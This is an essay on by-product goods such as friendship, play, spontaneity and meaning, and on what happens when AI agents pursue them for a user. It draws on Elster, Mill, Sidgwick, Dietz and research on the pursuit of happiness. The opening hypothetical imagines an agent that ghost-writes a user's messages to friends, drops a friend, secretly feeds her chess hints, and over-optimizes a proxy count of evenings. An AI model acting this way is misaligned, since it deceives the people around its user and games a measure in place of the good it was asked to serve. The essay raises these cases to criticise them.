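# Goods that arise as by-products, and what happens when AI systems aim at them

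## What by-product goods are and why AI raises the question

A by-product good is one that people wholly or largely lose when they pursue it directly. Spontaneity is the standard example, because a person who sets out to act spontaneously is following a plan. Philosophers have made similar claims, with varying confidence, about happiness, friendship, absorbed play and the sense that one's life has a point. Most of that writing concerns what people can do for themselves. AI raises a newer form of the question because companies now sell AI agents that pursue goals on a user's behalf, and some of those goals are by-product goods.

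### Mara's request

A hypothetical user, Mara, illustrates the difficulty. She has a personal AI agent that can act through her calendar, email, bank card and smartwatch without asking her each time. She tells it she wants to sleep better, be closer to her friends, enjoy her Thursday chess evenings with a neighbour as much as she used to, and feel that her life has more purpose.

Sleep seems like an easy goal for the agent. The watch records how long Mara sleeps, and the agent can move her late calls, dim the lights at ten and order thicker curtains. People who try hard to fall asleep often lie awake, but none of these changes requires Mara to try.

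Helping with friendship also starts out easy. The agent finds a free evening, books a table and reminds Mara that a friend's mother is in hospital. Suppose it then writes Mara's message of concern, sends it at the hour when such messages get the warmest replies, and stops inviting a friend whose replies have become less warm. Each step might raise some measure of closeness, but a friend who learned of the arrangement would have reason to wonder whether Mara had been in touch at all.

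With chess, the agent could keep Thursdays free, or slip Mara just enough hints to win slightly more than half her games. The hints might well make the evenings pleasant, but it is hard to say in what sense Mara would be winning. Purpose is the oddest of the four. The agent could sign Mara up for Saturdays at a food bank, and she might come to care about the place. But if she goes in order to feel purposeful, and checks on the way home whether it has worked, she is thinking about herself rather than the food bank.

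These are intuitions about a made-up woman, and they prove nothing yet.

### States that are essentially by-products

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster gives the strictest account of such goods in *States that are essentially by-products*, a chapter of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016). He describes mental and social states that arise only through actions people take for some other end. Nobody can produce such a state intelligently and intentionally, because the attempt prevents it. Someone who tries to be spontaneous may still get there by luck, after giving up and relaxing, but not by carrying out the plan.

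The word "essentially" matters in this definition because many things are by-products without being essentially so. Someone who cycles to work to save the fare also gets fitter, but they could have got fit on purpose by joining a gym. Spontaneity can't be achieved by aiming at it in this way. To put a state in Elster's class, then, one has to show that seeking it fails, not just that it usually turns up unsought. A designer who observes that most friendships begin by accident still doesn't know whether an agent can arrange one.

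In an earlier article with the same title, published in 1981, Elster describes a writer who wants posterity to remember him as a diarist of unrivalled sincerity. Elster calls this as confused as the wish to be well known as an anonymous donor. The two wishes seem to fail for different reasons. It is logically impossible to be both well known and anonymous, while the diarist's problem is psychological, because thinking about future readers leads him to write for them. Elster adds that words such as "dignity" and "wisdom" sound faintly ridiculous when people apply them to themselves. He calls the general tendency to pursue such states "excess of will".

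Two mistakes follow, in Elster's account. The moral fallacy of by-products is trying to bring such a state about, which is tempting because some of these states are useful or desirable. The intellectual fallacy is explaining such a state as the result of action designed to produce it, when its presence is a sign that nobody took such action. Mara would commit the moral fallacy if she told her agent to make her spontaneous at dinner. The company behind the agent would commit the intellectual fallacy if it noticed that its users were at ease with their friends and credited this to a feature called "Connection". Companies are probably more exposed to the intellectual fallacy than individuals, because they have before-and-after charts, which prompt people to look for an explanation.

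Both charges hold only if the state belongs to the strict class. If ease among friends is an ordinary by-product, like the cyclist's fitness, then the feature may deserve the credit. Elster considers the objection that some technology might produce these states indirectly, and how far his class extends depends on whether that objection succeeds.

Few of the goods on Mara's list clearly fit the strict definition. People join clubs to make friends, for example, and some succeed. The wider term "by-product good" therefore covers both Elster's states and goods that can survive some direct pursuit but lose most of their worth when pursued more.

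### The paradox of hedonism

The best-known claim of this wider kind, the paradox of hedonism, is that people who aim at their own pleasure or happiness tend to get less of it.

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in his *Autobiography*, traced his version to a breakdown in the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty. For some years he had wanted to reform the world and had counted on that aim to keep him happy. In a dull mood, he asked himself whether he would feel great joy if every reform he hoped for came about at once. He realized he would not, and months of dejection followed. His mood began to lift within about half a year, when he happened to read and wept over a passage in the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel in which a boy comforts his family after his father's death.

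Mill still believed that happiness is the end of life and the test of all rules of conduct, but he changed his mind about how to reach it. "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so," he wrote. He now thought that people find happiness by fixing their minds on something else, such as the happiness of others or an art they pursue for its own sake.

This combines two separate claims. The first is about direct pursuit, which means choosing each action because one expects it to produce the good. Mill recommends indirect pursuit instead, which means aiming at something else that tends to bring the good about. The second is about monitoring, which means checking, during an experience, how much of the good one is getting. The famous sentence is about monitoring, and the story behind it is too, in large part. Mill already had an aim outside himself before his crisis, yet asking himself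 a question about his own happiness still brought the crisis on. (He also admits that he used to congratulate himself on the happiness his aim secured, so perhaps the aim was already turning into a means.) The distinction matters for software because software can do either without the other. A watch that prompts Mara to rate her day every evening monitors her happiness without pursuing it. An agent could pursue it by quietly rearranging her week, without ever asking her how she feels.

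Mill's evidence is his own recollection, and he was fairly careful with it. He offered the theory for people with only a moderate capacity for enjoyment, whom he took to be the great majority, and he assumed that their circumstances were otherwise fortunate. At his lowest, he read all of Byron to see whether the poems would rouse some feeling in him, and they did not help. In 1828 he picked up Wordsworth out of curiosity, expecting no relief, and found a great deal. Although this episode fits the theory almost too well, Mill did not explain it by what he was expecting. He thought that Byron's state of mind was too like his own, and that Wordsworth's poems gave him the feelings he lacked.

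The name of the paradox comes from Henry Sidgwick, who wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that "the impulse towards pleasure, if too predominant, defeats its own aim." Sidgwick thought the effect was scarcely visible in passive pleasures of the senses, since a glutton does not lose his appetite by dwelling on the pleasures of eating. He found it in active enjoyments such as sport, study and art, where people feel the keenest pleasure when, for a time, they want the thing itself and forget about the pleasure.

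Sidgwick observed that before a game begins, an ordinary player has no particular desire to win it. The player wants the pleasant excitement of the struggle, but that excitement generally requires a desire to win, which the contest itself produces. So Mara can sit down to chess on a Thursday for the sake of a good evening, provided she cares about winning while she plays. An agent that keeps the evening free does not obviously interfere with this, but one that interrupts the game to ask whether she is enjoying herself probably does.

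Sidgwick thought people could pursue pleasure successfully. Later in the book, he calls the pursuit "practically self-limiting" because a person who pursues happiness rationally will put the aim partly out of sight and alternate it with an absorbing interest in other things. He saw no great difficulty in this, because people often lose sight of their ends, and do so routinely in their pastimes. He also described a man who finds life dull and takes up scientific or socially useful work merely to be occupied. The work is irksome at first, but, as the man foresaw, he comes to care about its goal and to enjoy the work. Mara might come to enjoy her Saturdays at the food bank in the same way. The only pleasure Sidgwick thought unavailable to anyone governed by self-love was that of complete self-sacrifice, which he considered too rare to count for much.

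Elster and Sidgwick would therefore give Mara's designer different advice. If a good behaves as Elster describes, pursuing it tactfully won't help, but if it behaves as Sidgwick describes, the risk depends on how prominent the aim becomes and when, and a designer can influence both.

### Objectives, proxies and Goodhart's law

An AI system's objective is the quantity that its developers train it to increase, or that its users instruct it to increase. Optimization is the search for the actions that increase that quantity most. Sleep can be measured roughly in hours, but friendship has no such unit. A developer who wants an agent to improve friendship therefore has to choose a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a satisfaction rating or the number of evenings Mara spends with friends.

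Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a proxy measure stops tracking its target once somebody optimizes it. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe the general failure as over-optimization, in which people optimize a metric that could improve a system so heavily that optimizing it further has no effect or does harm.

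A proxy can work well for a while. Suppose Mara's agent measures her friendships by counting her evenings with friends. In the first month, it clears work from her Tuesdays and she sees more of the people she likes, so the count rises and her friendships grow stronger. By the sixth month, the easy gains have run out, and the agent is filling her week with half-hour drinks with acquaintances, each of which counts as an evening. The count keeps rising, but her friendships stay the same or get worse.

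Goodhart's law and the problem of by-product goods have different remedies, though the two are easy to confuse. Goodhart's law concerns a gap between the measure and the good, and a better measure narrows that gap. With a by-product good, the damage comes from pursuing the good itself. If Mara's agent could measure the depth of each friendship perfectly, and chose every message to deepen it, Goodhart's law would not apply, but the friend might still object to the messages. An agent in ordinary use could have both problems at once, and its developers could not tell from a falling score alone which one they had.

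### Why the question is now practical

Until recently no product could have taken on Mara's request, but several companies now sell agents that could at least attempt it. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had extended its Dots agents from subscribers paying $100 a month to those paying $20. Dots browse the web, send emails and make purchases on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a rival that works across people's everyday apps and learns from conversation what matters to them.

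So far, published tests of such agents have focused on errands. OpenAI's *LifeVal* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks, covers finding childcare, managing finances and dealing with government paperwork. Forlini also lists booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. A tester can check most of these by looking at the outcome, such as whether the groceries arrived, but can't check in that way whether Mara has grown closer to her friends.

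The companies want their agents to do much more than run errands. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (2026), an essay by the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promises everyone an agent that will work around the clock "to improve your relationships, health, career, finances, home management, hobbies". Osmonbekov (2026), reporting on the essay for *Fortune*, contrasted its domestic vision with other laboratories' focus on automating work. Zuckerberg writes that his own agent monitors his sleep, plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter at weekends, orders the ingredients and makes suggestions while they bake. This need not do any harm, and an agent that only handles the ingredients may leave a father more attention for his daughter. But Zuckerberg lists relationships alongside finances without suggesting that the two might call for different kinds of help.

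*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes making human flourishing itself "a technical target" for AI development, though it warns against treating wellbeing as a single objective to maximize.

Mill and Sidgwick were writing about people who pursue their own happiness, so the same person both aimed at it and enjoyed it. Mara's agent separates the two roles. Mara could play chess and see her friends without thinking about her own wellbeing, while the software aims at little else. That might remove the difficulty entirely, or only move it somewhere harder to notice.

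### What a designer has to settle

Anyone who has to build Mara's agent, or to judge it, faces these questions, and the later answers lean on the earlier ones:

1. Does the good in question really resist direct pursuit, and if so, why?
2. How strong is the evidence that pursuing, monitoring or scheduling a good does harm?
3. Does the harm carry over when someone or something else does the pursuing?
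4. Should the system aim at the good, at something that tends to produce it, or at an aim that it serves best by not consulting it?
5. What should developers measure, and how do measures of wellbeing fail once a system optimizes them?
6. When the system itself offers care, can its reason for caring spoil the care?
7. Do AI companions, the chatbots that people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support, add to human friendship or displace it?
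8. What becomes of play, effort and meaningful projects when a system can remove every obstacle?
9. Can a system provide the conditions of a good, meaning the time, skills, freedoms, people and settings that let it arise, and leave the good itself alone?
10. How can anyone test whether a system in daily use has left the good intact?

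## Deciding whether a good resists direct pursuit, and why

Elster defines what it means for a good to resist direct pursuit completely, but his definition doesn't settle which goods do. A designer who counts too many goods as completely resistant may withhold help that would have benefited Mara. The natural place to start is Elster's argument that such goods exist.

### Elster's argument

*States that are essentially by-products* opens with a person trying to produce a state in himself by willing it. In his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Richard Holton mentions the novelist Stendhal, who wanted to be natural, and the Dadaists, who wanted to be spontaneous. Their problem differs from weakness of will. Someone who wants both to lose weight and to eat cake could satisfy either desire, whereas Stendhal had a single desire that he could not satisfy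 by acting on it. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, describes cases like Stendhal's as one contradictory desire, and also gives the examples of willing an absence of will and willing oneself to believe something.

One objection is that people rarely produce states by willing them anyway. Many people lower their blood pressure with tablets, though nobody does it just by deciding to. Elster himself raises the objection that even if the will cannot command these states, there might be technologies that bring them about indirectly. A man who feels stiff at parties could drink two glasses of wine or take a year of improvisation classes.

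Elster concedes part of this. His earlier book *Ulysses and the Sirens*, named for the hero who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast, was about how people can sometimes choose their own constraints. In the preface to *Sour Grapes*, he keeps that idea but admits that he had applied it too enthusiastically to character. He now thinks people can achieve something by planning who they will be, but only within limits. He still denies that people can deliberately bring about everything that results from action.

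Elster also thinks that some indirect methods fail for much the same reason as direct ones. The political philosopher Brian Barry, reviewing the book for the London Review of Books in 1983, cited Elster's example of a person who goes to Calcutta in order to feel his duty to humanity and not merely understand it. Elster doubts that the experience could affect anyone self-centred enough to go for that reason. The trip is a technology in the relevant sense, but the traveller is still preoccupied with himself when he arrives.

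A state belongs to the strict class only if indirect methods of achieving it fail as well as direct ones. Sleep does not belong, at least for people on whom sleeping pills work, because taking a pill in order to sleep is an indirect method that succeeds.

Elster then turns to attempts to produce such states in other people, beginning with commands. When a photographer tells a sitter to act naturally, obeying means following an instruction about how to look, so if she does look natural, it is probably because she has stopped paying attention to the instruction. The command "be spontaneous" fails in the same way. Such commands can also do harm, because the sitter may have been at ease until the photographer told her to act naturally.

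A man might also try to impress a guest without words, by leaving a volume of Hegel open on the table before she arrives. If she guesses why it is there, she will think less of him than if he had left the table bare. Unlike someone who tries to be spontaneous, he has done exactly what he planned, and the plan fails because of what the guest believes. Elster thinks artists constantly face the temptation to impress, in the form of bravura and narcissism. He finds a similar pattern in irrational political systems, where the government fails at whatever it attempts and can take credit only for results it never intended.

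But the guest might not guess. Elster considers the objection that a person could get the effect by faking the uncalculating behaviour that normally produces it. He tries to answer this, but a complete answer is hard to imagine, because confidence tricksters make a living this way. Skilful fakers sometimes win another person's admiration on purpose, so admiration is not essentially a by-product. Faking does not make them deserve it, though. A designer therefore has to decide whether the user is asking to be admired or to deserve admiration. An agent that wrote Mara's messages could probably make her friends feel that she cared about them without making her care.

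### The case for a smaller class

Barry thought the basic idea sound. He agreed that a person who does a kind act to get a glow of self-approval won't get it if the glow comes only to people who acted for some other reason. But he thought Elster took the idea too far and called things psychologically impossible without much reason. To Barry, the Calcutta trip is only a dramatic version of something everybody does. People turn away from upsetting experiences or seek them out, depending on how they want to feel, and these methods work even though people know what they are doing.

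Barry's other example concerns juries. The French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville held that jury service matters chiefly because it educates the jurors. Elster commented that jurors would spoil this effect if they thought the trial's main purpose was their own civic spirit. Barry grants in his review that jurors have to take the verdict seriously. But he says it is not impossible, though it may take some "mental gymnastics", for them to do so while believing that the main point of concentrating on the verdict is the education they get from it.

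Barry seems right about this, up to a point. The ulterior aim can be the main one, but it probably cannot be the only one. A juror can give the evidence full attention while the ulterior reason stays in the background, as it does for Sidgwick's player, but there has to be a verdict worth getting right. If the judge announced that she would discard the verdict unread because the trial was really a civics lesson, most jurors would struggle to keep caring about it.

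Holton's distinction between conceptual and causal problems helps with disputes like this. He writes that the problem with trying to be spontaneous is conceptual, while the problem with trying to sleep is causal, because humans might have been able to fall asleep by trying, although for most people, and certainly for most insomniacs, trying makes things worse. He places relaxing and being modest somewhere in between. The two kinds of problem call for different evidence. No experiment could find someone who was spontaneous by following a script, since following a script would not count as spontaneity, but an experiment could find people who sleep better when they try to. The problem with the Calcutta trip looks causal, so Elster would be wrong about it if a few self-centred travellers came home changed.

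Even the conceptual case may not hold over a longer period. Early Chinese philosophers thought a great deal about wu-wei, literally "without doing". *Effortless Action* (Slingerland, 2000) explains that the term refers to the actor's state of mind and not to idleness. A person in wu-wei makes choices and concentrates hard, but acts on spontaneous inclination, without inner struggle, and still does what the situation calls for. The ideal is usually associated with Daoism, but Slingerland argues that the early Confucians shared it.

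None of these thinkers believed that their readers had reached wu-wei yet, so the readers had to strive for it. But striving seems bound to spoil a state that is free of striving. Slingerland (2014), in *The Paradox of Wu-Wei*, argues that this tension drove early Chinese theories of human nature, self-cultivation and government.

The philosophers still proposed ways to reach wu-wei, which Slingerland describes in his book *Trying Not to Try*. Confucians recommended hard work on ritual, music and ancient texts. Bongrae Seok, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, compares the result to jazz improvisation, which is both spontaneous and refined. Daoists preferred to interfere as little as possible with the flow of things. The Daoist Zhuangzi recommended "fasting" the mind, clearing it of ulterior motives.

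The comparison with jazz suggests that people can deliberately pursue some of what Elster classes as by-products. A pianist who practises for ten years in order to improvise well is pursuing spontaneity deliberately, and she often succeeds because she has stopped thinking about it by the time she performs. But she cannot make tonight's solo spontaneous by choosing every note this afternoon. "Spontaneity" therefore covers two goods: fluency, which people can acquire by training, and the absence of a plan, which they cannot bring about by planning.

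The philosopher David Nivison, on whose work Slingerland draws, described a "paradox of virtue", in which being conscious of an act's virtue while doing it makes the act less than fully virtuous. Long practice may cure this self-consciousness, but it need not change a person's motive. Early Chinese writers also credited people in wu-wei with a charisma that attracts others, which gives schemers a reason to fake wu-wei. According to Seok, Slingerland separates the social manoeuvres of "village poseurs" from serious efforts to become good. A student who masters the rituals to gain a following may learn beautiful manners without becoming good.

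Some of the paradox may also depend on the translation of *wu wei*. *WuWei Revisited*, a post on a Chinese philosophy blog, favours "non-interference" over "non-purposive action" for the *Laozi*, the classic Daoist text. On that reading there is much less to explain, because a parent or a ruler can decide not to interfere and then not interfere.

### Why wanting only pleasure might fail

Happiness is harder to diagnose, because planning a pleasant afternoon involves no contradiction. In *Explaining the Paradox of Hedonism*, Dietz (2018) defines the paradox narrowly, as the idea that making pleasure the only thing you desire for its own sake can be self-defeating. He asks why pleasure should be different from the many aims that single-mindedness helps people achieve. For example, people normally expect a student who ultimately cares only about doing well at school to do better than one who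 has other concerns.

One common explanation is that people are poor judges of what will make them happy, so they do better by aiming at something else. Dietz takes an example from the philosopher Ben Eggleston, who suggests that people overestimate what extra income will do for them and underestimate the misery of a longer commute. The philosopher Daniel Haybron cites evidence that people imagine how an event will feel when it happens and then assume the feeling will last far longer than it does. If this is the whole explanation, the only problem with aiming at pleasure is that people do it badly, and a better forecaster could fix that.

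Another explanation appeals to special goods, such as love, friendship and community. The philosopher Michael Stocker argued that these are among the greatest sources of pleasure, and that people who do everything for their own pleasure cannot have them. Such people never act for a friend's sake, so they do not have friends. Dietz leaves open whether it is impossible for them to have these goods or only unlikely.

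His own explanation develops a thought from Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century English moralist. Butler held that happiness consists in gratifying particular passions such as curiosity, ambition and compassion, so a person who wanted only happiness would have nothing to gratify. Dietz thinks that the simplest versions of this fail, partly because people can take pleasure in things that are not so. Al Gore may have been happy for a while in 2000 because he believed that he had won the presidential election. Dietz therefore replaces getting what one wants with believing that one is getting it, and he builds his argument on two premises:

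- The desire-belief condition: people are pleased at a given moment only if, and because, they desire something for its own sake and believe that it is so.
- Independence: rational people believe something only on what they take to be evidence that it is true whether or not they come to believe it.

A rational, well-informed man who has never wanted anything for its own sake except his own pleasure would never be pleased. By the desire-belief condition, he can be pleased only by believing that he has been, is or will be pleased. If he has never been pleased, he has no past pleasure to enjoy remembering. He could believe that he is pleased now, but the belief would be true only because he held it, which Independence rules out. He could look forward to being pleased tomorrow, but tomorrow's pleasure would need a belief about pleasure on some further day, and he will not live for ever. Nor can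 he be pleased today only because he expects to be pleased tomorrow, and pleased tomorrow only because he remembers being pleased today. Tomorrow's pleasure would then depend on his expecting it, which Independence also rules out.

Dietz compares the hedonist to Miranda, a patient in another philosopher's example, whose placebo will cure her only if she believes it will. Once she learns that the pill is a placebo, she loses her grounds for believing it will work. Someone who simply likes running doesn't have this problem, because she sees that she is running and is pleased. In Mongin's terms, the hedonist has to will himself to believe something, which Mongin thinks nobody can do.

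Better information would help the person who forecasts badly, but it makes things worse for Dietz's hedonist, who can be happy only if he is mistaken or ignorant about what will please him. On Dietz's account, selfishness isn't the source of the problem either. If two people in love each want nothing except the other's pleasure, neither has anything to be pleased about until the other is pleased, so they face the same circularity as the hedonist.

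It is doubtful how much of this applies to real people. Dietz acknowledges that both premises are controversial, and some readers will reject one of them because together they imply that his hedonist can never feel any pleasure. For those readers he suggests a weaker version, in which much human pleasure comes from believing that things people want for their own sake have come about. Neither version gives Mara a reason to stop consulting her own pleasure. She wants to beat her neighbour at chess and wants her friend's mother to recover, so she has plenty to be pleased about, and she can choose between a concert and a walk by asking which she would enjoy more. She does have reason to avoid losing her wants for things other than pleasure. Mill's warning about asking yourself whether you are happy is a separate matter, because Dietz's hedonist would fail to feel pleasure even if he never asked.

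A designer might not avoid the challenge by giving up pleasure as the measure of a good life. Dietz argues in *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism* that the same challenge applies to theories on which wellbeing is getting what one wants.

### Four ways that pursuit can spoil a good

Neither Elster nor Dietz sorts the cases by why direct pursuit fails. Most seem to involve attention, motive, belief or a poor proxy for the good, and a designer would have to respond differently to each.

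Attention to the goal may crowd out the activity that would have produced it. A chess player who wonders whether she is having a good time misses her opponent's threat, and an insomniac who keeps checking whether he is falling asleep stays awake. As Sidgwick saw, whether attention to the goal does harm in these cases depends on when it occurs.

With some goods, the motive is part of the good. Friendship is the clearest example, because it involves caring about a friend for the friend's own sake. Better timing does not supply that motive. Suppose a man visits his aunt every week to secure an inheritance. He may be so absorbed in her stories that he never thinks of the money while he is there, but if he would stop coming the day she changed her will, he is not a good nephew. His motive would have to change, as the motive of Sidgwick's bored man did.

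Other goods, such as compliments, apologies and presents, depend partly on why the recipient thinks someone gave them. A man's sincere apology can fail because his wife thinks a lawyer drafted it, and a calculated compliment can please someone for years if they believe it was sincere. A designer can ask how much of the good would remain if the recipient learned exactly how it came about.

Finally, the pursuer may be aiming at a poor proxy for the good. A man who takes a better-paid job with a two-hour commute wanted happiness but pursued income. Software that optimizes a proxy fails in the same way, but more persistently. Goodhart's law describes this kind of failure. It does not show that the good resists direct pursuit, because people who understood the good clearly might pursue it without difficulty, so it is worth ruling out before concluding that the good is a by-product.

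### Sorting six goods

In the table, "strict" means that no deliberate method produces the good, however roundabout, and "partial" means that some deliberate methods do.

| Good | Attention | Motive | Recipient's belief | Poor stand-in | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Yes: effort and clock-watching keep people awake | No: sleep is sleep, whatever one's reason for wanting it | No: nobody gives it | Sometimes: hours in bed are not hours of rest | Partial: a dark room or a pill can work |
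| Happiness | Yes: checking on it interrupts whatever was pleasant | In part: some of its best sources, such as friendship, need another motive | Rarely: it matters mainly when the pleasure comes from another person's kindness | Yes: people overrate income and underrate commutes | Partial: people can plan enjoyable things, provided they want something besides pleasure |
| Spontaneity | Yes: people who watch themselves become stiff | Yes: carrying out a plan to be spontaneous is still carrying out a plan | Sometimes: charm fades when others see it as a technique | Sometimes: people copy the mannerisms of ease | Strict for the absence of a plan, partial for fluency, which people can train |
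| Friendship | Somewhat: a person who is assessing the evening listens less | Yes: caring about the friend for the friend's sake is part of it | Yes: a friend who suspects a strategy pulls back | Yes: evenings and replies are easy to count | Partial: people can seek out company and may come to care, but they cannot care on demand |
| Play | Yes: asking whether it is fun breaks the absorption | Yes: the player has to want to win, or to play well, while the game lasts | Sometimes: a win loses its worth when the winner learns that the opponent let it happen | Sometimes: wins and hours played are not enjoyment | Partial: people can arrange a game for pleasure and then forget the reason |
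| Meaning | Yes: checking for it turns attention back to oneself | Yes: the work has to matter for some reason besides the feeling it gives | Sometimes: people feel foolish on learning that someone invented a task to make them feel useful | Yes: a feeling of purpose can attach to something worthless | Partial: people can take up work for a poor reason and later find a better one |

Only spontaneity has a strict entry, and it covers just one of the word's two senses. Elster might want to add friendship, since it looks conceptually impossible to care about a friend for the friend's own sake as a means to something else. But the contradiction lies in having both motives at once as one's whole reason, and people who join a choir because they are lonely usually start with one motive and acquire another. An agent that found Mara a choir would be using an indirect method that has worked for many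 people.

The table's entry for meaning is the least certain, because philosophers disagree about what meaning is. If it is only a feeling that one's life has a point, Mara could in principle get it from a drug, and it would resist pursuit no more than sleep does. If it requires a connection to something worth doing, the drug would give her only a substitute. The table is based on the second view. Mara probably holds it too, since she would hardly be content to learn that the food bank had been throwing away the boxes she packed.

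The columns also differ in how far we can fill them in by reflection alone. The entries under motive rest mostly on what friendship, play and the other goods are, so reflecting on cases is a reasonable way to check them. The entries under attention are causal claims about what happens when people try to get a good or check how they are doing. These claims sound plausible, but that isn't enough to establish them, since Elster's remark about the traveller to Calcutta sounded plausible too.

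## Weighing the evidence that pursuit, monitoring and scheduling do harm

Psychologists can test Mill's warning by asking some people how happy they are during an activity and comparing them with people who aren't asked. They can also test pursuit by telling some people to try to be happy. The results give Mill some support, though less than later summaries suggest. Judging how happy one is seems to do more harm than wanting to be happy.

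### Trying to be happy while listening to music

In *The pursuit and assessment of happiness may be self-defeating* (2003), Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein played Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* to four groups of listeners. They told one group to try to feel as happy as possible and asked another to move a slider throughout the piece to show how happy they were. A third group did both, and a fourth just listened. Before and after the music, everyone rated their mood on number scales and adjusted a drawn face between a frown and a smile.

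Monitoring reduced the happiness that listeners reported on both the numerical and face scales. Trying to be happy also had a harmful effect, mainly on answers to a question about mood. Each instruction therefore seemed to do some harm by itself, as one would expect if pursuit and monitoring are separate problems.

The researchers chose this music because its discords make it hard to tell whether one is enjoying it, and they expected it to frustrate people who were trying to be happy. A favourite song might have given a different result. They also raise the more awkward possibility that the slider made people more accurate about how they felt. Listeners without a slider may have reasoned afterwards that they had just heard some music and so must be feeling good. If so, monitoring corrected a mistake without reducing anyone's enjoyment. Schooler and colleagues reply that, either way, the people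 with sliders believed they were less happy. That is a reasonable reply if what matters is how Mara thinks her evening went, but it doesn't settle whether the evening was any worse.

Their chapter also describes earlier experiments on how reflection affects people's judgement of what they like. In one, people tasted and rated five strawberry jams. Their ratings correlated 0.56 with those of expert tasters, but the correlation was only 0.16 for people who had first listed their reasons for liking or disliking each jam. In another, people who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with it two weeks later. A very quick rating seems to avoid the problem. When people who had just analysed their relationships had to rate them within three seconds, their answers predicted their later ratings as well as the answers of people who had not reflected. An agent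 that asks Mara for a quick score after chess may therefore distort her judgement less than one that asks her to explain her answer.

### Disappointment on New Year's Eve

Schooler and colleagues also studied New Year's Eve, when many people try hard to have fun. In the last week of December 1999, they emailed friends, colleagues and mailing lists and recruited 475 people, who described their plans for the evening, how much they expected to enjoy it, and how much time and money they expected to spend on it. Over the next two months, the researchers wrote to them again to ask how it had gone. They found that 83% had enjoyed the evening less than they expected, and the average shortfall was 1.62 points on a ten-point scale. It was 2.43 points for people who had planned a big party, 1.57 for those who had planned a small celebration, and 0.9 for those who had planned no celebration.

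The researchers analysed actual enjoyment minus expected enjoyment, so a person can score badly and still have enjoyed the evening very much. Someone who expects a 9 and gets a 7 scores −2, while someone who expects a 4 and gets a 4 scores 0 despite enjoying the evening less. *The paradox of pursuing happiness* (Zerwas and Ford, 2021), a review of this research, describes the people with the biggest plans as the least happy afterwards, which this score cannot establish.

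This way of scoring also partly builds in the link between high hopes and disappointment. Even if people's expectations had nothing to do with how their evenings turned out, each extra point of expected enjoyment would lower the score by one point, because the researchers subtracted it. The scale also stops at 10, so people who expected a 10 could only break even or be disappointed.

The published figures make it possible to undo the subtraction. Let A be actual enjoyment, E expected enjoyment, T the time people expected to spend preparing and M the money they expected to spend, with c a constant. The regression, an estimate of how the score changed with each of these when the others stayed the same, came out as:

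A − E = c − 0.82E − 0.27T − 0.13M

Adding E to both sides gives:

A = c + 0.18E − 0.27T − 0.13M

So people who looked forward to the evening more enjoyed it slightly more. The figure for preparation time doesn't change, so the scoring cannot explain it. Among people with equal expectations and budgets, those who planned to spend longer preparing had a somewhat worse time. The figure for money was too uncertain to tell from zero. The finding about preparation time is the study's best support for the paradox, but it has other explanations. Someone who spends two days cooking for a party may enjoy it less because she is tired.

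### Wanting happiness and worrying about it

Another drawback of telling people to be happy is that they may guess what the experimenter hopes to find. In *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Happy?* (2011), Mauss, Tamir and colleagues therefore tried to make people value happiness without giving them any instruction. They showed 69 women a made-up newspaper article. Some read that happier people do better in their relationships, work and health, and the others read the same about people who judge things accurately. Each woman then watched a two-minute film, either of a figure skater winning a gold medal or of a happy couple, the wife's sudden death and the husband coming home to an empty house.

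The women who had read about happiness reacted less positively to the skater than the other readers did, but the two groups reacted alike to the bereaved husband. Mauss and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked the women how much they liked two abstract shapes. This tests mood indirectly, because people in good moods tend to like things more.

The researchers traced the effect to disappointment. Women who had read about happiness said they tried harder to feel good during both films, so effort alone cannot explain why they felt worse only during the happy one. But during that film, which showed a skater, they also reported more disappointment than the other group, averaging 3.06 against 1.71 on a nine-point scale. When the researchers controlled for disappointment, the article no longer had a significant effect on the emotions the women reported. Someone who feels flat while watching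 a triumph may blame herself, because she can't attribute the feeling to the film as she could with a sad one.

This explanation is plausible, but only 35 of the women watched the happy film, and they reported their disappointment and their emotions in the same session. Disappointment was only weakly linked to how much they liked the shapes. Mauss and colleagues suggest that self-monitoring may have affected mood on that measure in some way other than through disappointment.

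They also surveyed 59 women in and around Denver who had all recently been through a stressful event. Those who valued happiness more tended to be less satisfied with their lives, but only if their overall stress was low. Among women with little stress, those who valued happiness one standard deviation more were on average 0.60 standard deviations less satisfied with their lives, while under high stress the difference was 0.03. But one statement in the questionnaire was "I would like to be happier than I generally am", and unhappy people have an obvious reason to agree with that.

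Zerwas, Ford and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness*, removed that statement, added two others and found that the questionnaire measured two different things. Aspiring to happiness means regarding it as very important. Concern about happiness means judging one's own level of it, as people do when they agree that "If I don't feel happy, maybe there is something wrong with me." The researchers had 1,815 participants in five samples and studied wellbeing in three of them, with 772 people. On average, concern correlated with overall wellbeing at −0.44, while aspiring correlated at −0.05, close to zero. In the two samples they followed up, concern also predicted lower wellbeing six months later.

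In one of these samples, 159 women kept a diary for eight days. Each day they recalled the best thing that had happened and recorded how they felt about their emotional reaction to it. Women who were more concerned about happiness reported more disappointment and other bad feelings about their reactions, and women who reported more of these feelings had lower wellbeing six months later. This fits the explanation that Mauss and colleagues gave for the skater film.

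But Zerwas and colleagues did not change anyone's level of concern, so concern might be a symptom of low wellbeing rather than a cause. It might also be one form of a general tendency to worry. When they controlled for general worry, 16 of the 20 links between concern and wellbeing remained significant. Three of the other four were in the only sample for which they had registered their predictions in advance. They also measured worry more thoroughly in that sample, with four questions instead of one, so general worry may explain more of the result than the other samples suggest.

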